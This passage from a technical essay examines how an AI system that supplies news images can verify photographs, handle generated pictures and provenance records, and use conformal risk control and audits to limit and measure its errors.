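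These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. The chatbots were already useful for finding clues, such as blurred shop signs, that a person could then verify. But the test contained only real photographs, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot accepts a fake.

### Generated pictures among the real ones

Chatbots can mistake AI-generated images for real ones. In November 2025, RNZ (2025) carried a report from the news agency AFP about a protest picture that someone had made with Gemini. Both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as genuine.

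Video game footage is also mistaken for real events. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* examined a clip from the military game Arma 3 that people had shared as real combat. Google's summaries described one frame as an air-defence system intercepting projectiles and another, from moments later, as a SpaceX rocket launch. Neither summary mentioned a game. A router could check several frames of a video and treat contradictory results as a warning.

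Search engines can also rank a generated picture above the real one. In 2023, the first Google result for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, was an AI-generated selfie, according to 404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square Tank Man Is AI Generated*. Google later removed it from that position. The fake had outranked one of the most famous photographs in the world, and a lesser-known event, such as a flood in a small town, has no such photograph to compete with a fake.

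The best recent measurement is *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), which examined the top 30 TikTok and Instagram results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and only around half of those were labelled. The Instagram results included just 13 such posts, of which 23% were labelled. More than 80% of the AI content was photorealistic. The sample covers a few days and includes heavily searched topics such as #trump and #health, so it can't be used to estimate the share of generated images in ordinary web image search.

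Search companies have started to add generated pictures themselves. Google announced in July 2026 that it was bringing image generation into AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Google brings image generation into AI Overviews as Google Images turns 25* (2026). In August, generated pictures appeared with recipe results, and Google then ended what it called a small experiment, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026).

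Readers can't be expected to tell generated pictures from real ones by eye. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people classify pictures as real or generated, and they were right 54% of the time. Pavão chose difficult cases, and people spent about seven seconds on each. An editor would take longer, but should still spend that time checking where the picture came from rather than looking for visual flaws such as odd fingers.

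### The facts around the picture

Photo captions and drawings of real events both depend on facts, and AI assistants often get facts and their sources wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, each time asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

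The reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini accounted for much of the total, with problems in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. The reviewers worked for broadcasters that lose readers to these products, which may have made them strict, but many errors were clear. In late May 2025, for example, three assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April.

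Reviewers found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll rises for days, and the assistants mixed reports from different dates. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. For a flood, the router should attach a time to every figure, as in "four deaths confirmed by Thursday noon", and prefer the latest official count.

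The assistants had improved somewhat. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the new round. The EBU doesn't appear to have repeated the study in 2026. In July it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Two other tests from 2026 had mixed results. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and almost 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current. The tests used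 different questions and standards from the EBU's, so they can't show whether the assistants have improved since 2025.

### What a provenance record establishes

C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a technical standard for recording where a picture came from. The records are also called Content Credentials. A camera that supports the standard computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, and an image generator can sign a record stating that it made the picture. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signatures.

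A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has since altered it without leaving a trace, but not that the caption describes the scene accurately. The camera's clock may be wrong, the photographer may have staged the scene, or someone may have photographed a generated picture on a screen. The router also has to decide whether to trust the signer.

The record still helps detect false captions. *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata* (2025) tests language models on judging whether a photograph's recorded place and date fit the article beside it. If an article is about a flood in November 2026 and the record gives March 2024, the router should reject the photograph without having to analyse the image.

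A missing record is very little help in telling whether a picture is a photograph or generated, because most older photographs never had one and a screenshot or an upload to a website can remove it. A record that names a generator is strong evidence that the picture was generated. Labels that depend on these records don't work when the records are missing. For example, TikTok's rules allow it to label a video automatically if Content Credentials are attached, but this misses videos that have lost them.

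Another kind of check compares the scene with outside evidence. *EviScene* (2026) presents a system for judging whether a picture's content is factual, whatever tool made it. For one test picture, the system had to find out whether a museum had opened or was still under construction. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each type of picture, was about 77% on pictures from the web. That is good enough to send doubtful pictures to an editor, but not to approve pictures automatically.

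### Labelled pictures and memory

If no photograph passes these checks, the router could offer a generated picture with a label. An experiment on memory suggests that a vague label isn't enough. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes. After a short game of Pac-Man, participants saw a second set, which depended on their group. The researchers had used AI to alter 12 of the photographs for some groups, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. They then asked everyone about the original photographs:

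| Second set | False memories of the 12 photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% |
| AI videos made from the originals | 23.7% |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% |
| AI videos made from the edited photographs | 38.7% |

People who saw the videos of edited photographs were also more confident in their false memories than the control group. Changes to the surroundings, such as the weather or the time of day, produced the largest relative increase in false memories, to 2.2 times the control rate. A generator would have to invent these kinds of details to depict a flood.

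All the second sets were labelled as AI-enhanced, so the experiment can't show whether the label helped, only that it didn't prevent the effect. "Enhanced" also suggests better colours rather than an added vehicle. Participants had seen each original for about five seconds, so someone who waded through the real flood would probably be harder to mislead. Still, a useful label should identify what is invented, as in this example: "Drawing based on witness reports. The water level is approximate."

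### The flood request, step by step

Suppose a news editor asks for a picture of last week's flood in the high street. The town, the street, the date and the rough depth must all be right. The router starts with text and finds that the river overflowed on Tuesday night. It then searches for pictures and gets eight:

- Three were already online before Tuesday, so they can't show this flood.
- Two show a town with the same name in another country.
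- One has a provenance record that names an image generator.
- Two show the right shop fronts under water. One of these has no known source, and the other has a named photographer.

Six of the eight are wrong, so κ is 0.75, the same as for the face-shaped bag. The router sends the credited photograph to an editor, who calls the photographer and confirms the date.

If the unsourced photograph were the only one available, the router could use the earlier cost figures to decide what to do. Suppose the photograph has an 85% chance of being right and a wrong front-page picture costs 300. Showing the photograph would then have an expected cost of 45, while human review costs 8 and declining costs 10. The router should send the request to an editor, or decline it if no editor is free.

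What it should do without a usable photograph depends on what the picture is for:

| Evidence | For a news report | For an article explaining how the street floods |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed photograph | Show it with its credit, place and date | Show it, with a diagram if useful |
| Reliable reports, but no confirmed photograph | State that no verified image was found | Offer a map or a labelled drawing |
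| Only unsourced reports | State this and pass the request to a person | Decline |

The message "no verified image was found" is different from "there was no flood", an unfounded denial of the kind that DeclineCraft counts as an error. If the router shows a photograph, it can also list the checks used to verify it. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* recommends that newsrooms explain how they verified an image, so that readers can learn to do the same.

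A drawing should also appear separately from the photographs. In August 2026, Google added its Nano Banana 2 generator to Google Earth and withdrew it in less than a day, after users made offensive scenes set in real places (Hong, 2026, *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*). Google acknowledged in a statement that people "uniquely trust Google Earth". A generated image of a flood would mislead more people there than in an app for making pictures.

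The Associated Press's rule is stricter than this table because it would exclude a realistic generated picture of the flood even if it were clearly labelled. But it has a looser exception that lets a newsroom publish a fake picture of the flood that is already spreading, if it is presented as a fake. A router that serves journalists should be able to find such a picture for them to publish this way. World Press Photo's standard has no such exception because it governs which pictures can win a contest.

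### When a reconstruction is justified

Some events are never photographed, such as a rescue in the dark or events in a prison where the government bans cameras. Refusing to generate any picture of them would help anyone who kept cameras out on purpose, since readers pay more attention to events they can see. Newspapers already print sketches of trials where cameras are banned, and readers can tell a sketch from a photograph.

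Witnesses may also need protection. In 2023, Amnesty International used AI-generated pictures to illustrate police abuses during Colombia's 2021 protests, explaining that real photographs could expose protesters to retaliation. The pictures were labelled but looked like photographs, and Amnesty withdrew them after critics argued that they could undermine its genuine evidence. A drawing would have protected the protesters just as well, and so would a real photograph with blurred faces if nothing else in it identified them. A provenance record can also expose people to retaliation if it includes the photographer's name or exact location, so a newsroom may have to check the full record privately and publish only part of it.

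A reconstruction also has to show details that nobody reported. A witness may remember a boat and two people on a roof, but the picture also needs a colour for the boat, clothes for the people and a height for the water. These details can change the story. *AI Visual Rhetoric in 2025 Wildfires* (2026) describes activists and other citizens using generated pictures to convey the devastation of the fires, and some news stories warning that such pictures exaggerated the scale. The evidence is anecdotal, but a prompt for a dramatic fire will probably produce a bigger fire than the witnesses saw.

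The router can limit this by linking each important detail to a statement and leaving the rest plain, with grey figures and no faces. It should also use a drawn style. The links let a reviewer compare the drawing with the statements line by line. Witnesses should give their accounts before they see any version of the drawing, because the memory experiment suggests that a convincing picture could change what they remember.

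## Testing the whole router and bounding its errors

A request for a flood picture passes through several checks, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Suppose the fidelity check lists the right requirements for 95% of requests, the identity check finds the right person or place for 97%, and the evidence check judges the sources correctly for 90%. If the checks succeed or fail independently, all three succeed on

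0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83

of requests. At least one check therefore fails on about 17% of requests, although no single check fails on more than 10%.

A failed check doesn't always produce a false output. If the fidelity check wrongly requires reference photographs for a dragon, the router may only run an unnecessary search. A later check may also catch an earlier mistake. Developers therefore need to judge finished outputs as well as individual checks. Each check's error rate still helps them decide what to repair. In this example, a perfect evidence check would cut the failure rate to 7.9%, compared with 14.5% for a perfect identity check. Developers can make the same comparison on a real router by having a person supply the correct result for one check while the others run as usual.

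### Failures that occur together

The checks are unlikely to fail independently, because the same requests are hard for all of them. The mayor of a small town may share her name with a footballer, appear in few articles and have a face that no generator has learned. When every check has to succeed, this overlap lowers the share of requests that fail. In the example, at least one check fails on 10% of requests if the failures overlap as much as possible, and on 18% if they never overlap.

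Correlation between errors does harm when one check is a backup for another. Suppose two models each miss 10% of false claims. If their misses are independent, only 1% of false claims get past both. If they miss the same claims, 10% do, and the second model adds nothing.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably comes from tempting wrong options, which open questions don't offer.

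Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the models had the right answer for 98.4% of questions. A router that has low confidence in an answer about the mayor's first year in office should therefore look for the town's records before it queries more models.

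Developers can also set one threshold for the whole chain. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) gives each stage of a language pipeline a doubt score and calibrates a threshold on the highest score, because if that score is below the threshold, the others are too. With a target of 90%, separate thresholds for three stages kept every score within bounds on 86.5% of test cases, while the single threshold did so on 96.4%. The scores measured the models' confidence in their own predictions, so the test doesn't show how often those predictions were right. A router could similarly release an output only if the highest doubt score from its checks is below a threshold calibrated on outputs that people have labelled.

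### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Chow's rule can't limit errors if the estimated probabilities are wrong. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, doesn't need accurate probabilities. It sets the threshold by counting actual errors on labelled data. For a router, the procedure could go like this:

1. Draw *n* past requests at random, run the finished router on them and record a confidence score for each output.
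2. Have people label each output right or wrong.
3. Choose a target α, the largest acceptable share of requests that end in a wrong release.
4. Start with a threshold so high that the router releases nothing, then lower it. At each step, count the wrong outputs *k* that the router would release.
5. Keep the lowest threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α, and use it for new requests.

With 499 labelled requests and a target of 2%, the router may release at most 9 wrong outputs, since (9 + 1)/(499 + 1) = 2%. The 1 added to the numerator counts the next request as an error. If that request comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 500. A threshold that lets through at most 10 errors in 500 therefore gives it at most a 2% chance of being a released error. This bound holds even if the confidence score is poor, but the router then has to withhold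 more good outputs.

The argument assumes that labelled and future requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails when hundreds of requests about a new event suddenly arrive, or when the system switches to a new generator or search engine.

The guarantee holds only on average over possible samples of labelled data, so a sample that happens to contain few errors can produce a threshold that is too low. It also limits wrong releases as a share of all requests, so if the router releases a tenth of requests, a 2% limit allows up to 20% of the released outputs to be wrong.

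Limiting the error rate among released outputs is harder, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate if most of the answers it removes are correct. The basic procedure works only if a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. A router's total cost also violates the condition, since a stricter threshold prevents errors but adds review fees. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such losses and to several thresholds at once, provided that the method for choosing the thresholds is stable enough.

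### Guaranteed abstention in practice

A recent test on mathematics problems shows both the benefit and the price. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve problems within a fixed number of tokens, then used conformal risk control to decide which answers to release. Their confidence score comes from a single attempt. It averages the 10% of tokens in the written answer that the model found most surprising. With 300 labelled problems and a target of 6.5%, at most 18 wrong answers could pass. These are the results on 300 new problems from the same set, Omni-MATH, with the tighter of two token limits:

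| | Right answer released | Wrong answer released | No answer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the threshold | 29.3% | 30.3% | 40.4% |
| With the threshold | 16.7% | 5.8% | 77.5% |

The system met its target, but it lost over two-fifths of its right answers, and about 26% of the answers it released were wrong. The threshold also had to come from similar problems. When Chen and Li chose it using a different collection of mathematics problems, a smaller model released every finished answer, and wrong releases reached 9.8% and 12.8% under the two token limits. Even with matching data, 8 of 36 settings missed their targets on the test problems. The guarantee allows this because it holds only on average.

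Some targets are out of reach without heavy abstention. Suppose 24 of every 100 answers are wrong and an operator wants at most 10% of released answers to be wrong. Even a perfect confidence score, which removes only wrong answers, has to remove enough of them that (24 − *x*)/(100 − *x*) ≤ 0.10, so *x* is at least 15.6. For a base error rate μ, the minimum share to withhold is

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

This formula comes from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026). It needs only an estimate of the base error rate, so an operator can use it before building anything. The paper also tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. The most successful of three methods could certify only 80 of them, mostly because the models made too many errors to meet the targets.

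Moving a threshold from one dataset to another failed in 14 of 16 attempts, and adjusting it after each released answer didn't reduce that number. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary changes if it releases anything and receives correctness labels only for released outputs. A monitor that also received labels for withheld outputs never exceeded the target on the 16 transfers. Saketos and colleagues' router received labels only for deferred requests, so it lacked them for the answers it released. A newsroom that wants protection during a flood needs labels for both released and withheld outputs.

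Theorems about abstention don't always provide this protection. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) have a model stop partway through an answer when its estimated chance of success falls too low. Their proofs that this method beats simpler rules assume that the chance of success is known exactly. In practice, the method raised a small model's accuracy on olympiad problems from 16% to 64% when it abstained on 90% of attempts. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on future errors.

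### Removing claims until the rest are reliable

The router can release some parts of a written profile of the mayor and withhold others. Mohri and Hashimoto (*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, 2024) split an answer into claims and remove the least certain ones. One of their confidence scores counts how often a claim reappears in five other answers to the same prompt.

To set the cutoff, they labelled the claims in GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For each answer, they found the lowest cutoff that left only true claims. For a target of 80%, the method sorts a dataset's 50 cutoffs and uses the 41st lowest. The cutoff a new answer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the 41st is high enough to leave only true claims with a probability of at least 41/51, or about 80%.

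On biographies from FActScore, the share of answers without a false claim rose from roughly a quarter to about 80%, while about half the claims remained. The results met the target on average over many random splits of the data, but the result for a single split typically varied by about 9 percentage points.

An 80% target allows one biography in five to contain a false claim, and the method treats a wrong birthplace and an invented fraud conviction alike. The earlier example required 99.8% confidence before including a conviction. Reaching that level for a whole biography would take at least 499 labelled biographies and might leave few claims in the text.

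True claims can also mislead when the filter removes the claims around them. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the original method counts a text as factual if each claim is true on its own. If a profile states that prosecutors charged the mayor with fraud and that a court acquitted her, the filter might keep the charge and delete the acquittal.

One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples shows that filtering can hide the ambiguity of a name. When the question was about John Estes, GPT-4's answer listed four men and included a note that more information was needed. After filtering, the answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Everything left was true, but someone asking about another John Estes would no longer learn from it that several men share the name.

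Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more limits in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, where they gave models reference material and filtered their answers. At strict targets, the filter often removed nearly everything, and an empty answer counted as factual. When the labelled claims came from a different model, factuality could fall below the target.

Plausible false claims did even more damage. When the researchers replaced some true claims with errors a model might make, factuality dropped sharply. Adding enough similar errors to the labelled data restored factuality to the target, but many more answers came out empty because the filter couldn't distinguish the convincing errors from true claims and had to delete both. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the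 question.

### What evidence costs

An operator may want to claim that fewer than 1% of the router's outputs are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen outputs would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 cases without an error support the claim with 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for the upper limit on the error rate after no errors in *n* cases:

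1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A single error makes the test more expensive:

| Errors found | Cases needed to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Conformal risk control can use a 1% target with only 99 labelled cases, but its guarantee is weaker. Its limit holds on average over possible samples, whereas the 299 cases support a claim about one particular router.

A good router can fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. Showing that the error rate is below a limit takes far more cases when the true rate is close to that limit. Under the method in *How many to sample?* (Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth, 2019), a guide to animal welfare audits, it takes about 29,800 cases to show that a true rate of 1% is below 1.1%. For the flood picture that could send rescuers to the wrong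 street, human review was worthwhile only if errors were rarer than 1 in 200,000. Showing that errors are that rare would take about 600,000 cases without an error.

Developers can also fool themselves by testing repeatedly. If they test ten versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, on separate samples of 299 cases, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version will make no errors. They should choose the version first and then test it on requests not used in its development.

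### Errors that an average hides

Suppose the router handles 10,000 requests in a day and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%. Of the 10,000 requests, 300 are about little-known people, and the router gets 60 of these wrong. That is an error rate of 20%, compared with about 0.4% (40 in 9,700) for the other requests. The operator could truthfully report 1% without revealing that most of the errors fall on the requests where a false picture is hardest for the public to recognise.

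The operator can give each group its own guarantee by labelling outputs from that group and setting a separate threshold for it. The router must identify the group before it releases anything, for example by counting independent sources about the person. In this case, the formula for minimum abstention gives (0.20 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 19.2%, so the router must withhold at least 58 of the 300 outputs to reduce the error rate among released outputs to 1%, even if its confidence score is perfect.

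Better sources can reduce how much the router has to withhold. Chen and colleagues found that, on biographies of less well-known people, the small model Qwen3-4B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when each had the person's Wikipedia page, though a private person may not have one.

An operator needs separate evidence for each group of requests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, in drug trials, the rule of three applies to each subgroup separately. The rule approximates the upper limit on the error rate as 3/*n* after *n* cases with no errors. To claim an error rate below 1% for requests about little-known people, an operator needs 299 error-free cases from that group. The group makes up 3% of requests, so a random sample of all requests would have to include about 10,000 cases to contain that many, far more than sampling directly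 from the group would require.

Testing ten groups at 95% confidence each takes 299 error-free cases per group, or 2,990 in total. But the chance that at least one of the ten claims is mistaken could be as high as 50%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 528 error-free cases per group, or 5,280 in total. An operator can't test this many cases for every combination of language, region and type of event, so it should start with the groups where errors are likely or do the most harm.

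### A test protocol

Testers should submit complete requests and judge what the user receives. An output fails if it shows the wrong person, contains a false required claim or depicts someone in a prohibited way. The following tests target mistakes that ordinary requests may not reveal:

| Test | Example | What the router should do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the purpose differs | The mayor's portrait for a birthday card and for a front page | Generate the first, and send the second to an editor with a photograph |
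| The purpose shouldn't matter | A dragon for a T-shirt and for a bedroom wall | Generate both |
| Namesakes | A mayor and a footballer with the same name | Identify the person from the context, or ask |
| An event after the training cutoff | Last week's flood | Search, and show a photograph with its date |
| Missing evidence | The same flood, after testers remove every reliable photograph from the search results | State that it found no verified image, or ask a person |
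| Misleading evidence | The same flood, with a planted photograph of an older one | Reject the planted photograph |

A pair should count as passed only if the router handles both requests correctly. A router that sends every portrait to an editor would get the front-page request in each pair right without assessing its purpose. Removing evidence tests the router in a similar way. If the router gives the same confident answer with and without the photographs, it isn't relying on them.

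Testers have to replace the recent events in the test regularly, because newer models' training data will cover the old ones. They should also keep some prompts private, so that developers can't tune the router to them. The test should include reviewers too, with the screens and workload they would have on a busy day.

These tests are good at finding faults, but they can't estimate the error rate in ordinary use because testers deliberately choose difficult cases. Estimating that rate requires random audits, including audits of outputs that no reviewer saw. Suppose the router releases 8,000 of its 10,000 daily outputs without review. If a program randomly selects 1% of those for people to check, they will check 80 a day and more than 299 in four days.

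The operator should decide in advance which audit results would trigger a response. If the true error rate were 1% and auditors checked 80 outputs a day, they would find four or more errors on fewer than one day in a hundred. Four errors in a day would therefore be a good reason to send more requests to human reviewers while developers look for the cause.

Auditors can check extra outputs about little-known people, as long as they then weight each group's error rate by its share of all outputs. If little-known people account for 3% of outputs, and auditors find error rates of 20% in that group and 0.4% elsewhere, the overall rate is 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.4%, or about 1%.

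People should do at least part of the auditing. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. An audit by a similar model would miss the same errors as the router. The human auditors should work from original sources, without seeing the router's confidence score.

### Measures to report

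Suppose that, on the same day, the router sends 1,500 requests to reviewers, who deliver an output for each, and declines the other 500. Full checks of that day's requests could produce these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong outputs among all requests | 100 of 10,000 (1%) |
| Wrong among outputs released without review | 70 of 8,000 (0.9%) |
| Wrong among outputs from reviewers | 30 of 1,500 (2%) |
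| Highest error rate in any group | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Needless refusals | 150 of 500 refusals (30%) |
| Review load | 100 hours, at 4 minutes per request |

A refusal is needless if the router had a permitted way to meet the request accurately. Operators can measure needless refusals only by auditing refusals as well as answers, since a user who gets no picture may leave without complaining. Partial answers need a similar check, because a profile with every doubtful claim removed may be too empty to use.

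The operator should also report the longest waiting time, the numbers of unnecessary searches and missed searches, and the total loss from errors. For figures based on samples, the report should include the sample size and the upper limit on the error rate.

A comparison between two routers is fair only if they send similar numbers of requests to human review and refuse similar numbers. If a new version halves the errors by sending twice as many requests to editors, its automatic decisions may be no better than before.
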